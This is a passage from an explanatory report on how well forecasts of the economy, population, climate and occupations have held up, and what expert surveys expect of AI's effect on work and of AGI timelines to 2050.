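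An earlier version of the study applied the best models to the United States, and the National Bureau of Economic Research published a summary of the results, *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2022). Those results can be compared with the assumptions of the Social Security Administration, which runs the American state pension and has to plan up to 75 years ahead.

| US yearly average, 2021–2045 | Middle forecast | 68% range | Social Security's low to high |
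|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per person | 1.5% | 0.7% to 2.3% | 1.2% to 2.1% |
| Growth in labour productivity | 1.5% | 1.0% to 2.0% | 1.2% to 1.9% |
| Inflation | 2.4% | −0.4% to 5.1% | 1.8% to 3.0% |
| Long-term interest rates | 1.0% | −1.7% to 3.7% | 3.3% to 5.1% |

These differences add up over 25 years. Output per person would be about 19% higher if it grew at 0.7% a year, and about 77% higher at 2.3%. The range for inflation is more of a problem for anyone saving for a child's education. Prices would fall by about a tenth at the bottom of the range and rise to about three and a half times their starting level at the top. The range is also designed to leave roughly a one-in-three chance that the true figure lies outside it.

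The model's interest rate forecast has done poorly so far. Long-term American rates rose above 3.7% in late 2022 and stayed above that level for most of the next three years. The forecast is for the average rate up to 2045, so it could still turn out right, but its middle figure of 1% looks unlikely.

The good results at 25 years are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a century and a half of data contains at most four 25-year forecasts per country that don't overlap. Accuracy also varies widely between countries. In the earlier version, Lunsford and West (2023) found that one of the better models produced ranges for economic growth that contained the true figure from 43% of the time in one country to 93% in another.

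These models predict an average over a whole economy and many years, in which good and bad surprises partly cancel out. They also assume that the economy will keep behaving broadly as it has since the nineteenth century, and Lunsford and West leave models that allow for structural change to later research. If AI made growth much faster, the ranges would be wrong. In either case, they can't be used to predict which occupations will share in the growth.

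### People who are already alive

Population is different because everyone who will be an adult at the end of 2044 is already alive or will be born by the end of this month. To estimate how many 65-year-olds there will be then, a demographer mainly needs to know how many of today's 47-year-olds will die before that, and death rates at those ages are low and change slowly.

The United Nations publishes the standard population projections, and its record for the world as a whole is good. In 1968 it projected a population of about 6.5 billion in 2000, which was 5% or 6% too high. Its 1973 figure of about 6.25 billion was less than 2% too high. Single countries are harder to forecast. *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a review by the US National Research Council, found that in past UN and World Bank projections the average error for a country grew from about 5% after five years to about 17% after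 thirty. Migration is one reason, since it changes national populations but not the world total.

Poast cites population as notoriously difficult to forecast over decades, despite all the data and effort. That is fair for totals that include people not yet born. Demographers have repeatedly misjudged birth rates. They failed to foresee the baby boom after the Second World War and then the speed of the decline that followed. In the early 2010s the UN expected South Korea's birth rate to rise slowly from about 1.3 children per woman, but it fell to 0.72 in 2023. The country had about 485,000 births in 2012 and 230,000 in 2023, so the school intake of 2030 will be less than half that of 2019. A South Korean who had planned a career in primary teaching around the UN's projections would have been badly misled, although the same projections were a good guide to the number of pensioners.

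The world's population will get older. In 2022, the UN projected that the share of people aged 65 or over would rise from 10% that year to 16% in 2050. In 2024, it projected that people aged 80 or over would outnumber infants by the mid-2030s. The number of old people is more certain than their share, which also depends on future births.

Because the population is ageing, a child born this month will have more old relatives and neighbours in the 2040s, and will probably pay higher taxes or retire later to fund their pensions. More old people will also need care, but demography cannot show whether that will create well-paid jobs.

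### Heat over a lifetime

Climate change is also fairly predictable in direction, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time and power stations and buildings last for decades. A 1972 forecast on Muehlhauser's list put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million in 2000, and it was about 370. The level in 1972 was about 327, so the forecasters overestimated the rise by roughly a quarter, which is respectable for a 28-year forecast.

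In *Global emergence of unprecedented lifetime exposure to climate extremes* (*Nature*, 2025), Grant and colleagues estimated how many heatwaves, floods, crop failures and other extremes people born in different years will live through in each place as the climate warms. They combined climate models with data on population and life expectancy. They called a person's exposure unprecedented if there was less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of experiencing that much in a lifetime without climate change.

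| Warming by 2100 | People born in 2020 with unprecedented exposure to heatwaves |
|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 52% |
| 2.7°C, roughly where current policies lead | about 83% |
| 3.5°C | 92% |

For people born in 1960, the figure is about 16%. At 3.5°C of warming, 29% of those born in 2020 would also have unprecedented exposure to crop failures, and 14% to river floods. The figures are probably a little higher for a child born in 2026, who will live slightly later in a warming world.

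These are projections, and nobody will be able to score them until late this century. They depend on future emissions, which are a political question. Poast argues that a good prediction is often conditional, with one answer if one thing happens and the opposite answer if another does. A parent can use such a prediction without knowing which condition will hold, if the answer is similar either way. That is true of heat, since even at 1.5°C of warming about half of these children will face unprecedented exposure. It is less true of floods, where the risk depends much more on the place and the amount of warming.

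Most of the difference between the warming levels appears after mid-century, so the climate of 2044 is easier to predict than the climate of the 2080s, when the same child will be approaching retirement.

### What a parent can rely on

The table ranks some features of the 2040s from most to least predictable.

| Feature of the 2040s | How far to rely on it | What could upset it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and ages of adults | Very far for the world, less for one country | Migration, war, a severe pandemic |
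| A hotter climate | Far for the direction, less for local effects | Emissions, mostly after 2050 |
| Average economic growth | As a wide range | A lasting change in productivity, including one caused by AI |
| Number of children born from now on | For the next few years only | Further falls in birth rates, or a recovery |
| Prices and interest rates | As a very wide range | Inflation, government debt, central bank policy |
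| Political borders | As a rough ranking of risks | Wars and secessions with causes particular to each place |
| Technology, and the work it changes | Hardly at all for details | Inventions, their cost, and how fast employers adopt them |

The order of the middle rows is debatable because birth rates and interest rates can't be compared on a common scale. The top and bottom are clearer. A family can be fairly sure that the child will grow up in a hotter world with an older population, and can consider that when choosing where to live or how much to save. But the choice of occupation depends mainly on the bottom row.

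## Forecasts of occupations, checked against what happened

Parents mostly want to know about work, and forecasts of work are better documented than forecasts of technology in general. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has evaluated its own ten-year projections for decades, and economists have compared the best-known prediction about automation with later employment figures. Ten years is much shorter than the eighteen a family has to plan for, so these forecasts were easier to make than the ones a family needs.

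### How BLS builds a projection

BLS starts with the population and works down to individual occupations. To project the number of workers, it multiplies the size of each age and sex group in the Census Bureau's population projections by the group's expected *labour force participation rate*, the share of people who have a job or are looking for one. BLS then projects how much the economy will produce, how that output will be divided among about 300 industries, and how many workers each industry will need.

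To get from industry forecasts to occupation forecasts, BLS uses *staffing patterns*, the mix of occupations within each industry, according to its *Methods of Projections Evaluation*. To take invented numbers, if hospitals will employ 6 million people in the target year and 30% of them will be nurses, hospitals will need 1.8 million nurses. Adding the nurses in clinics, schools and other workplaces gives the total for the occupation. An occupation can grow because its industry grows or because it makes up a larger share of the industry's staff. In BLS's experience, industry growth matters more.

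AI can enter at the last step, when analysts change a staffing pattern because they expect a technology to save labour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reads the research and interviews experts to decide where this is likely, and it expects most of the changes in computing, the arts and media, business administration and law. The adjustments are small. *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026), an article in the Bureau's own journal, names AI as a reason to expect 5.1% fewer insurance claims adjusters in 2034 and 4.9% fewer medical transcriptionists. It projects almost no change for paralegals and a rise of 1.7% for interpreters and translators, compared with 3.1% for all jobs. (In August 2026 BLS began to publish AI exposure scores as well, but BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* makes clear that they do not forecast growth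 or decline.)

The newest projections, for 2025 to 2035, show office and administrative jobs falling by 4%, the steepest fall of any group, and healthcare support jobs rising by 13.3%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics advises readers to focus on the direction and relative size of such changes, not the exact figures. It seems fair to judge the older projections by direction and relative size too.

### The projections for 2014 to 2024

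BLS sorts all occupations into 22 major groups, such as legal work or production. Its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 reports that BLS correctly projected whether a group would grow or decline for 86% of the groups, or about 19 of the 22.

This is less impressive than it sounds. Only four of the groups declined, so anyone who had said "every group will grow" would have been right about 18. BLS had projected two declines. (Its counts do not quite fit together. With two declines projected and four observed, the number of mistakes has to be even, so BLS could have been right about 18 groups or 20 but not 19. In either case it beat the simple rule by two groups at most.)

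BLS projected that occupations would grow by 6.5% on average, but they grew by 12.9%. It expected six groups to grow by more than 8.5%, but fourteen did. BLS attributes the difference to the recoveries after the 2007–2009 recession and the pandemic, since its projections leave out booms and slumps.

An error in the total may not matter to someone choosing between two occupations if both grow by more than expected. For this reason, BLS also tests how well it projected the mix of jobs. It adds up the gaps between each occupation's projected and actual shares of all employment. For detailed occupations, the gaps totaled 19.6 percentage points, about 7% less than the 21.1 points for the naive model, which keeps each occupation's share at its starting level. BLS was more accurate for 475 occupations, and the naive model was more accurate for 345.

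This total counts each misplaced job twice, once for the occupation with too many jobs and once for the one with too few. Halving the figures shows that BLS put about 9.8% of jobs in the wrong occupation, and the naive model about 10.6%. Because the naive model assumes no change, its error also measures how much the mix of jobs changed. After ten years, about nine jobs in ten were still where the 2014 pattern would have put them. A parent who knew only the 2014 mix of jobs could have predicted the later mix nearly as well as one who had studied the projections.

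### Three earlier rounds

The earlier evaluations cover single occupations as well as groups. They also test whether BLS could predict which occupations would grow faster than the economy as a whole, the question that matters most for choosing a career.

| | 2004–14 | 2006–16 | 2008–18 | 2014–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth, projected | 13.0% | 10.4% | 10.1% | 6.5% |
| Average growth, actual | 3.4% | 3.6% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
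| Direction right | 82% | 78% | 78% | 86% (groups) |
| Faster-than-average occupations picked correctly | 58% | 57% | 52% | not given |
| Error in job shares, BLS | 13.6 | 14.5 | 14.7 | 19.6 |
| Error in job shares, naive model | 15.6 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 21.1 |

Recessions explain most of the errors in average growth. BLS made its 2004 projections before the financial crisis and assumed full employment in 2014, when the labour market had still not recovered. BLS gives the same explanation for 2006–16. The larger errors in job shares for 2014–24 may partly come from a change of method, because that evaluation includes occupations whose definitions changed, which earlier evaluations left out.

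The table has no column for 2010–20 because BLS decided not to evaluate projections for a year in which a pandemic had disrupted the figures. That is reasonable for judging a forecasting method, but a student who chose a career in 2010 still had to face the job market of 2020.

Whether BLS's 78% accuracy on direction is good depends on how often occupations grow at all. *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (2022), an article Michael Handel wrote for BLS, has figures for 669 occupations, about 42% of which shrank between 1999 and 2018. Predicting that every occupation would grow would therefore have been right only about 58% of the time over those years. BLS did much better than that, so it has some ability to tell a shrinking occupation from a growing one.

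The 52% that BLS reports for 2008–18 is harder to interpret because it could measure two things. In Handel's data, only about four in ten occupations outgrew the economy, because a few large ones pulled up the average. If 52% of the occupations that BLS expected to grow faster than average did so, its forecasts were a bit better than random picks. If 52% is the share of all occupations for which BLS correctly predicted faster or slower growth than average, predicting "slower" for every occupation would have been at least as accurate. Either way, a list of occupations forecast to grow fast is weak evidence about any one of them.

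Outside economists reached a similar conclusion about the older projections that BLS published in 1989. Stekler and Thomas (2005), in *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000*, compared them with naive models and found the two about equally accurate in most cases. The projected labour force was only 0.2 million too high in a total of 140.9 million, but this was luck. The Census Bureau had underestimated the population, BLS had overestimated the share of people who would work, and the two errors cancelled out.

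BLS overestimated how many women would work because the rise in their participation slowed unexpectedly. In 1988, 75.2% of American women aged 35 to 44 were in the labour force. BLS projected 84.9% for 2000, but the actual figure was 77.3%. Across fourteen groups of men and women, BLS predicted the direction of change correctly for nine, a result Stekler and Thomas could not distinguish from chance. Assuming that the 1988 rates would stay the same would have given a smaller error in most of the groups.

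### Right direction, wrong size

BLS's best large success was in health care. In the 2014–24 round, it missed the employment share of healthcare practitioners, the group that includes doctors and nurses, by only 0.04 percentage points, while the naive model missed it by 0.55. BLS could rely on the fact that an ageing population was bound to need more treatment. But even in a growing industry, it is hard to tell which workers will benefit. The same reasoning worked badly for healthcare support jobs, such as aides and assistants, whose share hardly changed. BLS missed that share by 0.46 points and the naive model by 0.02.

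The most striking failure was the forecast for data scientists, who use statistics and programming to find patterns in large data sets. Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, found that BLS had projected 23% growth in their number despite early signs of demand, and that the actual growth was 553%. Classification may explain some of the gap, since data scientists had no category of their own until 2018. BLS now expects their number to grow another 34.6% by 2035, which puts them among the ten fastest-growing occupations.

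Heppner thinks BLS often gets the direction of change right but has underestimated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two or three. Veneri (1997), a BLS economist, found similar caution in its projections for 1995, which had the right direction for all nine major occupational groups of the time but were too low for six. Handel's figures for 2008 to 2018 show how far off the projections for individual occupations could be.

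| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Personal financial advisers | +30.1% | +30.4% |
| Lawyers | +13.0% | +8.5% |
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Labourers and freight movers | −0.8% | +27.5% |
| Journalists | −6.3% | −28.3% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
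| All 27 occupations in Handel's study | +7.8% | +7.5% |

The projection was almost exactly right for the 27 occupations combined, but it was useless as a measure of risk for programmers, because a projected decline of 3% over ten years would deter few people from entering an occupation.

The outlook for customer service changed quickly. After the 32% rise in the table, BLS projected a 2% fall from 2019 to 2029. The Daily Herald reported from BLS data that the country had 130,180 fewer customer service representatives in May 2025 than twelve months earlier, a drop of 4.8%. BLS has also identified 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs in total, as exposed to AI. According to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026), employment in these occupations fell by 0.2% that year while total employment rose by 0.8%. One year is weak evidence, but so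 far BLS again looks right about the direction, and customer service employment has fallen faster than it expected.

### How 47% of jobs came to be "at high risk"

BLS assumes that technology will change work at about its usual pace. Other researchers have instead asked which jobs machines could do. The most famous study is *The Future of Employment*, which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University released in 2013 and published in a journal in 2017. They concluded that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation within perhaps a decade or two. Newspapers and governments repeated the number, and researchers applied the method to dozens of other countries.

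Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, reconstructed the method, which has four steps.

Frey and Osborne began with 702 occupations in O*NET, an American government database of the tasks and abilities each occupation involves. At a workshop in Oxford, they and a group of machine learning experts chose 70 occupations they felt confident about. For each one, they asked whether the best computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They answered yes for 37 and no for 33.

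Next, they identified three kinds of ability they thought machines would struggle with, which they called bottlenecks. *Perception and manipulation* covers work with the hands, particularly with odd-shaped objects or in cramped spaces. *Creative intelligence* covers originality and the fine arts. *Social intelligence* covers negotiating, persuading, understanding other people's reactions and caring for them. They used nine of O*NET's ratings, such as finger dexterity and persuasion, to represent the three bottlenecks.

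They then fitted a statistical model that predicted the experts' yes-or-no answers from the nine ratings, and used it to give each of the 702 occupations a probability of automation. They counted occupations with a probability of at least 0.7 as high-risk. Those occupations accounted for 47% of American jobs in 2010.

So the number depends on 70 judgements by one group of people, which a model then extended to the whole economy. It is an estimate of what machines might become able to do. Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear, but they also suggested that high-probability occupations were likely to go relatively soon, and many readers noticed only that suggestion.

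Coelli and Borland found several weaknesses. The experts had marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although O*NET lists interviewing staff and interpreting a company's results among their tasks. The experts were also told to assume that the data would be available, even though gathering information is a large part of many skilled jobs. The cut-off of 0.7 was also arbitrary. In Coelli and Borland's version of the calculation, raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the share of jobs at high risk from 64% to 31%.

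Another weakness is the assumption that an occupation disappears all at once. People with the same job title do different things, and a machine may take over some of their tasks and leave the rest. Other researchers tried to allow for this by using a survey of what individual workers do, and concluded that only 9% of American jobs were at risk. Coelli and Borland are not convinced by that number either, because the survey sorts workers into just 39 broad groups, which blurs the differences between occupations. The estimate can be 9%, 31%, 47% or 64% depending on the method, so it is of little use for planning.

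### What happened to the high-risk jobs

The ranking of occupations could be informative even if the 47% figure is not. If Frey and Osborne were right about what machines do badly, the occupations they rated high-risk should at least have done worse than the others.

In Coelli and Borland's regressions on American data for 2013 to 2018, employment grew by about 7.4% in high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the others, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The relationship was clearer when they used the full range of probabilities instead of a single cut-off. But it mostly disappeared once they accounted for an older and simpler distinction between routine work, which follows set steps, and all other work. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1% in those five years, while other kinds of work grew by 11% or 12%. Economists had been warning about routine office work since at least 2003,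 and the new probabilities added almost nothing to that warning.

Some forecasts were also badly wrong. Frey and Osborne put personal care aides, who help old and disabled people at home, at high risk of automation, but the number of aides rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to more than 2 million in 2018.

Handel collected 27 occupations that well-known works on automation use as examples, from truck drivers to lawyers. Together they made up about a fifth of American jobs. Employment in them grew by 7.5% from 2008 to 2018, slightly more than the 6.6% for all jobs. It grew by 13.9% in the ten occupations that only the newer robots and AI seemed to threaten, compared with 2.7% in the seventeen that older kinds of computing had already affected.

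Handel also calculated that for employment to fall by 47% over twenty years, it would have to fall by about a quarter in each decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15% of occupations shrank that fast, and they tended to be small, with 9% of all jobs. This comparison is a fair test of the 47% figure as a forecast, which is how many people read it, although Frey and Osborne were writing about what was technically possible.

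The pattern outside the United States is similar. Across 21 countries, employment in the decade or so before the pandemic grew by 6% in jobs at high risk of automation and by 18% in jobs at low risk. Total employment rose in every country.

All these figures end before ChatGPT's release. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the National Bankers Association, followed 70 occupations from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by 3% on average in the occupations Frey and Osborne had rated high-risk and by 6% in those rated moderate, but rose by 8% in those rated low-risk. Average pay rose by more than 20% in all three categories.

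The averages need some care. The 70 occupations were not a random sample, since they come from lists of the jobs for which AI is currently most and least useful. Each occupation also counts equally, whatever its size. One of the high-risk occupations is fashion models, whose employment grew by 131%. Without them the high-risk average would be about −6%, the same as for the moderate group. The range inside each category is far wider than the gap between them:

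- High risk: from −51% for telemarketers to +131% for models. Employment fell in 21 of 36 occupations.
- Moderate risk: from −45% for production workers' helpers to +29% for personal financial advisers. Employment fell in 11 of 18.
- Low risk: from −16% for mathematicians to +55% for prosthodontists, dentists who replace missing teeth. Employment fell in 8 of 16.

The scores have some predictive value. High-risk occupations have done worse than low-risk ones in each of these comparisons, and telephone and clerical work has declined, as Frey and Osborne's reasoning implied. But half of the low-risk occupations in the latest check also lost jobs. A teenager who used the scores in 2019 to choose between two careers would have gained only a slight advantage.

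### The abilities that machines were supposed to lack

Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks amounted to a list of "AI-proof" skills, drawn up by specialists who had thought carefully about the limits of their own field. Broady and colleagues later checked how well each bottleneck had held up.

Of the barriers to automation, creative intelligence weakened the most obviously. Frey and Osborne had doubted that anyone could turn creativity into code. By 2024, people rating jokes without regard to who had written them scored those from ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model, as high as the human ones or higher. Programs now compose music from a written description. Programming is creative work too, and Spotify has announced that most of its developers now review code written by AI and no longer need to write it themselves.

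Social intelligence has become less of a barrier to automation. In a 2025 study at the University of Geneva, several AI models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people. The models could also write new test questions. In another study, though, ChatGPT's answers to medical questions were more neutral than people's and contained less hope and reassurance. Choosing the right answer on a test is also different from calming a frightened patient or settling a strike.

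The evidence on perception and manipulation comes mostly from demonstrations. A four-legged robot can return shots at badminton, and the humanoid robot Atlas can pick up an object it has dropped, though it wasn't specifically trained to do so. The gap between people and robots is narrowing, as Broady and colleagues conclude. But a badminton court is flat and well lit, unlike many of the places where roofers and plumbers work, and few employers have replaced these workers with machines.

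The barriers to automation gave way in almost the reverse of the order implied by Frey and Osborne's 2013 probabilities. Frey and Osborne gave roofers a 90% probability of automation, cement masons 94% and dishwashers 77%, but writers 4%, editors 6% and journalists 7%. When researchers at Microsoft studied how people used its AI assistant in 2024, they found it most useful for writing, editing, programming, selling and customer service, and least useful for physical work. Coelli and Borland had already noticed in 2019 that Frey and Osborne's model gave higher probabilities to occupations that needed more dexterity, although Frey and Osborne described dexterity as a barrier to automation.

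From 2019 to 2024 the number of roofers rose by 5%, which is unsurprising if robots cannot yet do the work. But the number of writers and authors also rose, by 4%, even though AI became able to write during those years. At least in the short run, a machine's ability to do a task did not determine what happened to the people who did it for a living.

Similar lists are common today and often include creativity, empathy and work with the hands. Such a list describes what is hard for machines when it is written. Frey and Osborne's began to fail on creative work about nine years after its release, when ChatGPT came out. A child born this month will not start work for at least eighteen years, so a list made now would have to last at least twice as long, and then through a career. We can't assume that the skills that look safest now, such as manual repair work, will last, because the experts of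 2013 were most confident about the 70 cases on which the whole ranking depended.

Being hard to automate does not make a skill valuable, either. People still work as dishwashers, but few parents hope their child will. A more useful question about any skill on such a list may be whether it would still be worth having if machines became good at it. Reading clearly would be, but proofreading as a trade would not; employment of proofreaders fell by a third between 2019 and 2024.

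### Jobs that no forecast lists

Every forecast described so far starts with a list of existing occupations, so it leaves out work that does not exist yet. BLS can add a new occupation only when the government revises its official classification, as it did in 2010 and 2018. Frey and Osborne could score only occupations listed in O*NET.

In *New Frontiers* (2024), the MIT economist David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were doing jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. They compared successive editions of the index of job titles that the US Census Bureau uses to classify the jobs people report, and noted when each title first appeared.

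Many of the new titles, though, are specialities within occupations that people in 1940 would have recognised, such as a nurse who specialises in a treatment that was once unknown. Entirely new occupations are much rarer. Coelli and Borland note in a footnote that occupations that had emerged since 1970 made up only 4% of American employment in 2013, mostly in computing and medicine. The 4% and 60% figures cover different periods, but that cannot explain most of the gap between them.

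New occupations also tend to start small, so a high growth rate can mean few new jobs. BLS expects the number of solar panel installers to rise by 36.5% between 2025 and 2035 and the number of wind turbine technicians by 29.5%, and both are among the five fastest-growing occupations. BLS projects that together they will add fewer than 15,000 jobs, while services for the elderly and people with disabilities, an established industry, will add 625,400.

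According to a popular claim, 65% of children now starting school will end up in jobs that have not been invented yet. The World Economic Forum repeated it in *The Future of Jobs* (2016), but its source was an online presentation, not research. A similar line had appeared in Cathy Davidson's book *Now You See It* (2011). The BBC radio programme *More or Less* looked for evidence for the claim in 2017 and found none.

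Autor's estimate allows a rough check on whether 65% is plausible. If 60% of workers were in new titles after 78 years, and the change happened at a steady pace, then the share in new titles after eighteen years would be:

1 − 0.4^(18/78) ≈ 19%

Here 0.4 is the share of workers who were still in old titles after 78 years. At that pace, about a fifth of workers in 2044 would have job titles that do not exist today, and at twice that pace, about a third would. To reach 65%, new titles would have to spread about five times as fast as they did between 1940 and 2018. AI might speed them up that much, but nobody who made the claim had measured such an increase, and the claim was circulating years before ChatGPT. If "job" means a whole occupation and not a title, the claim is even further from the historical record.

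The difference between titles and occupations matters more to a family than the percentage. If most new work grows out of existing fields, a child can prepare for it without knowing what it will be called. Someone who studied statistics in 2000 could not have planned to become a data scientist, but was in a good position when employers began looking for people to do that job.

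## Expert forecasts of AI and work to 2050

Since 2025, researchers have asked economists and AI specialists whether AI will change how much paid work there is for people, which a list of occupations can't show. They have asked for probabilities and dates. Most of the forecasts are for 2040 or 2050, so nobody can score them yet, but a few can already be checked against events.

### What economists expect by 2050

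*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 401 members of the American public and 38 *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents took eight hours on average, whereas the forecasters in the 25-year study by Philip Tetlock, a co-author of the paper, were rushed. The economists and AI specialists earned $100 an hour.

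The respondents answered carefully, but they may not be representative of experts in general. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 finished the survey, of whom 121 met the criteria. The researchers adjusted the economists' results for experience and continent, but could not adjust for whatever made some economists willing to spend a working day on questions about AI.

Respondents first read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Under moderate progress, it can handle almost all freelance programming jobs that take such a person up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. Under rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.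 An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The descriptions don't specify how much employers would use these abilities.

On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. They then forecast the American economy under each scenario and gave an overall forecast that accounted for all their uncertainty.

| Economists' median forecasts for 2050 | Recent level | Slow progress | Overall | Rapid progress |
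|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation | 62% | 59.2% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | about 4% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55.5% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Typical household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $91,864 | $93,175 | $100,000 |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 3% | 25% | 40% | 62% |

All groups expected labour force participation to fall further if AI progresses faster. An ageing population would lower participation anyway, so Karger and colleagues compared the slow and rapid scenarios to isolate the effect of AI. The gap is 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million people at today's population, which they round to 10 million. They warn that the two scenarios would probably differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough estimate of AI's effect.

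Unemployment hardly changes in these forecasts because the rate includes only people who are looking for work. People who give up looking leave the labour force, which lowers the participation rate instead. The economists expected 10% unemployment among 20-to-24-year-olds in 2050 under rapid progress, well within the historical range.

The medians don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. When the researchers combined the economists' individual ranges into one distribution, the middle 80% for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid progress ran from 44.8% to 64.7%. At today's population, the top of that range would mean more people working or looking for work than now, and the bottom would mean about 46 million fewer.

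The groups agreed fairly well about how many people would work but much less about which jobs they would do, which matters more to someone choosing a career. Under rapid progress, the economists expected care and service work to grow from 46% of the labour force to 57% by 2050, blue-collar work to shrink from 13% to 8%, and white-collar work to stay at about 20%. The superforecasters put white-collar work at 16%, and the public expected care and service work to shrink to 42%.

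Surprisingly, the economists expected most of today's workers to be succeeded by other people even if machines could outdo people at most tasks by 2030. In their written explanations, they cited slow adoption, new kinds of work and government responses. Karger and colleagues suggest that the survey's prominent charts of past data may also have drawn answers towards past values.

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about the economy

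Two people who forecast different futures for work may disagree about how able AI will become, or about what an able AI would do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that forecasters mostly disagree about AI. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the *variance* of the forecasts, a standard measure of spread:

total variance = average variance within the scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

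The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if everyone knew how fast AI would progress. The second comes from not knowing. The researchers then divided each term again, into the doubt in each economist's own mind and the differences between economists. (They combined slow and moderate progress into one scenario, because they had asked for full ranges only under rapid progress and overall.)

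| Source of the spread in forecasts of participation in 2050 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own doubt, at a given pace of AI | 56.7% |
| Differences between economists, at a given pace of AI | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own doubt about the pace | 3.5% |
| Differences between economists about the pace | 0.2% |

The pace of AI explains little of the variance because the economists thought it would make a modest difference to participation. They gave rapid progress a 14% chance and expected 55% participation if it happened. Their overall forecast was 58.3%, so they must have expected about 58.8% otherwise. The variance from that gap of 3.8 points is 0.14 × 0.86 × 3.8², or about 1.7. The total variance is about 45, so pace explains roughly 4% of it, close to the published figure.

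If this is right, a family that learned today how good AI would be in 2030 would still know little about how many people will have jobs in 2050. But economics may explain less of the disagreement than this suggests, because the scenarios stop at 2030. Two economists who both assume slow progress until then may have very different ideas about AI in 2045, and the method counts that as a disagreement about the economy. Forecasters can also picture different kinds of AI when they read the word "rapid". Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think the written explanations were consistent enough for it to matter little.

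Some of the disagreement about 2050 may come from different assumptions about retirement or immigration rather than AI. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes projections for the US Congress, puts labor force participation in the late 2040s at 62.1%. That is nearly 3 points above the economists' figure for slow progress, a gap more than half as large as the one they attributed to AI.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

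Because a single survey soon goes out of date, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, began a monthly one in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds. The panel, known as LEAP, had 339 experts from universities, companies and policy institutes, along with superforecasters and members of the public.

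The median expert expected people to use AI in 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The median forecasts for 2040 were that 30% of adults would use AI for companionship or emotional support every day, and that AI would use 12% of the country's electricity. The experts often disagreed widely. A quarter of them thought most of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040 would come from drugs AI had helped discover, while another quarter put the share below 10%.

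In this panel, computer scientists, economists and people in industry gave similar answers on average, and answers differed far more within each profession than between professions. A parent would therefore probably learn little from looking at each profession's forecasts separately.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's estimates, made in April and May 2026, of when *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, would exist. To count as AGI, a commercial AI system would have to beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance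 by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

These figures imply very roughly a 30% chance that AGI will exist by 2044. (A straight line between the 2039 and 2050 figures gives 36%, and 80% of that is 29%.) The definition doesn't cover physical work or whether employers would use the system, so 30% is not the chance that jobs will have disappeared.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous math problems, and by 2025 only one had been solved. LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve another, or substantially help to, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert gave about 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81% for 2040, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

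In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced an AI-assisted, computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the pattern of prime numbers.

The question may still not count as answered under the rule that Murphy and colleagues wrote for it. The answer is "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. The help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five mathematicians in the field agree that the AI-assisted part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI." Without a credible report, the answer is "no".

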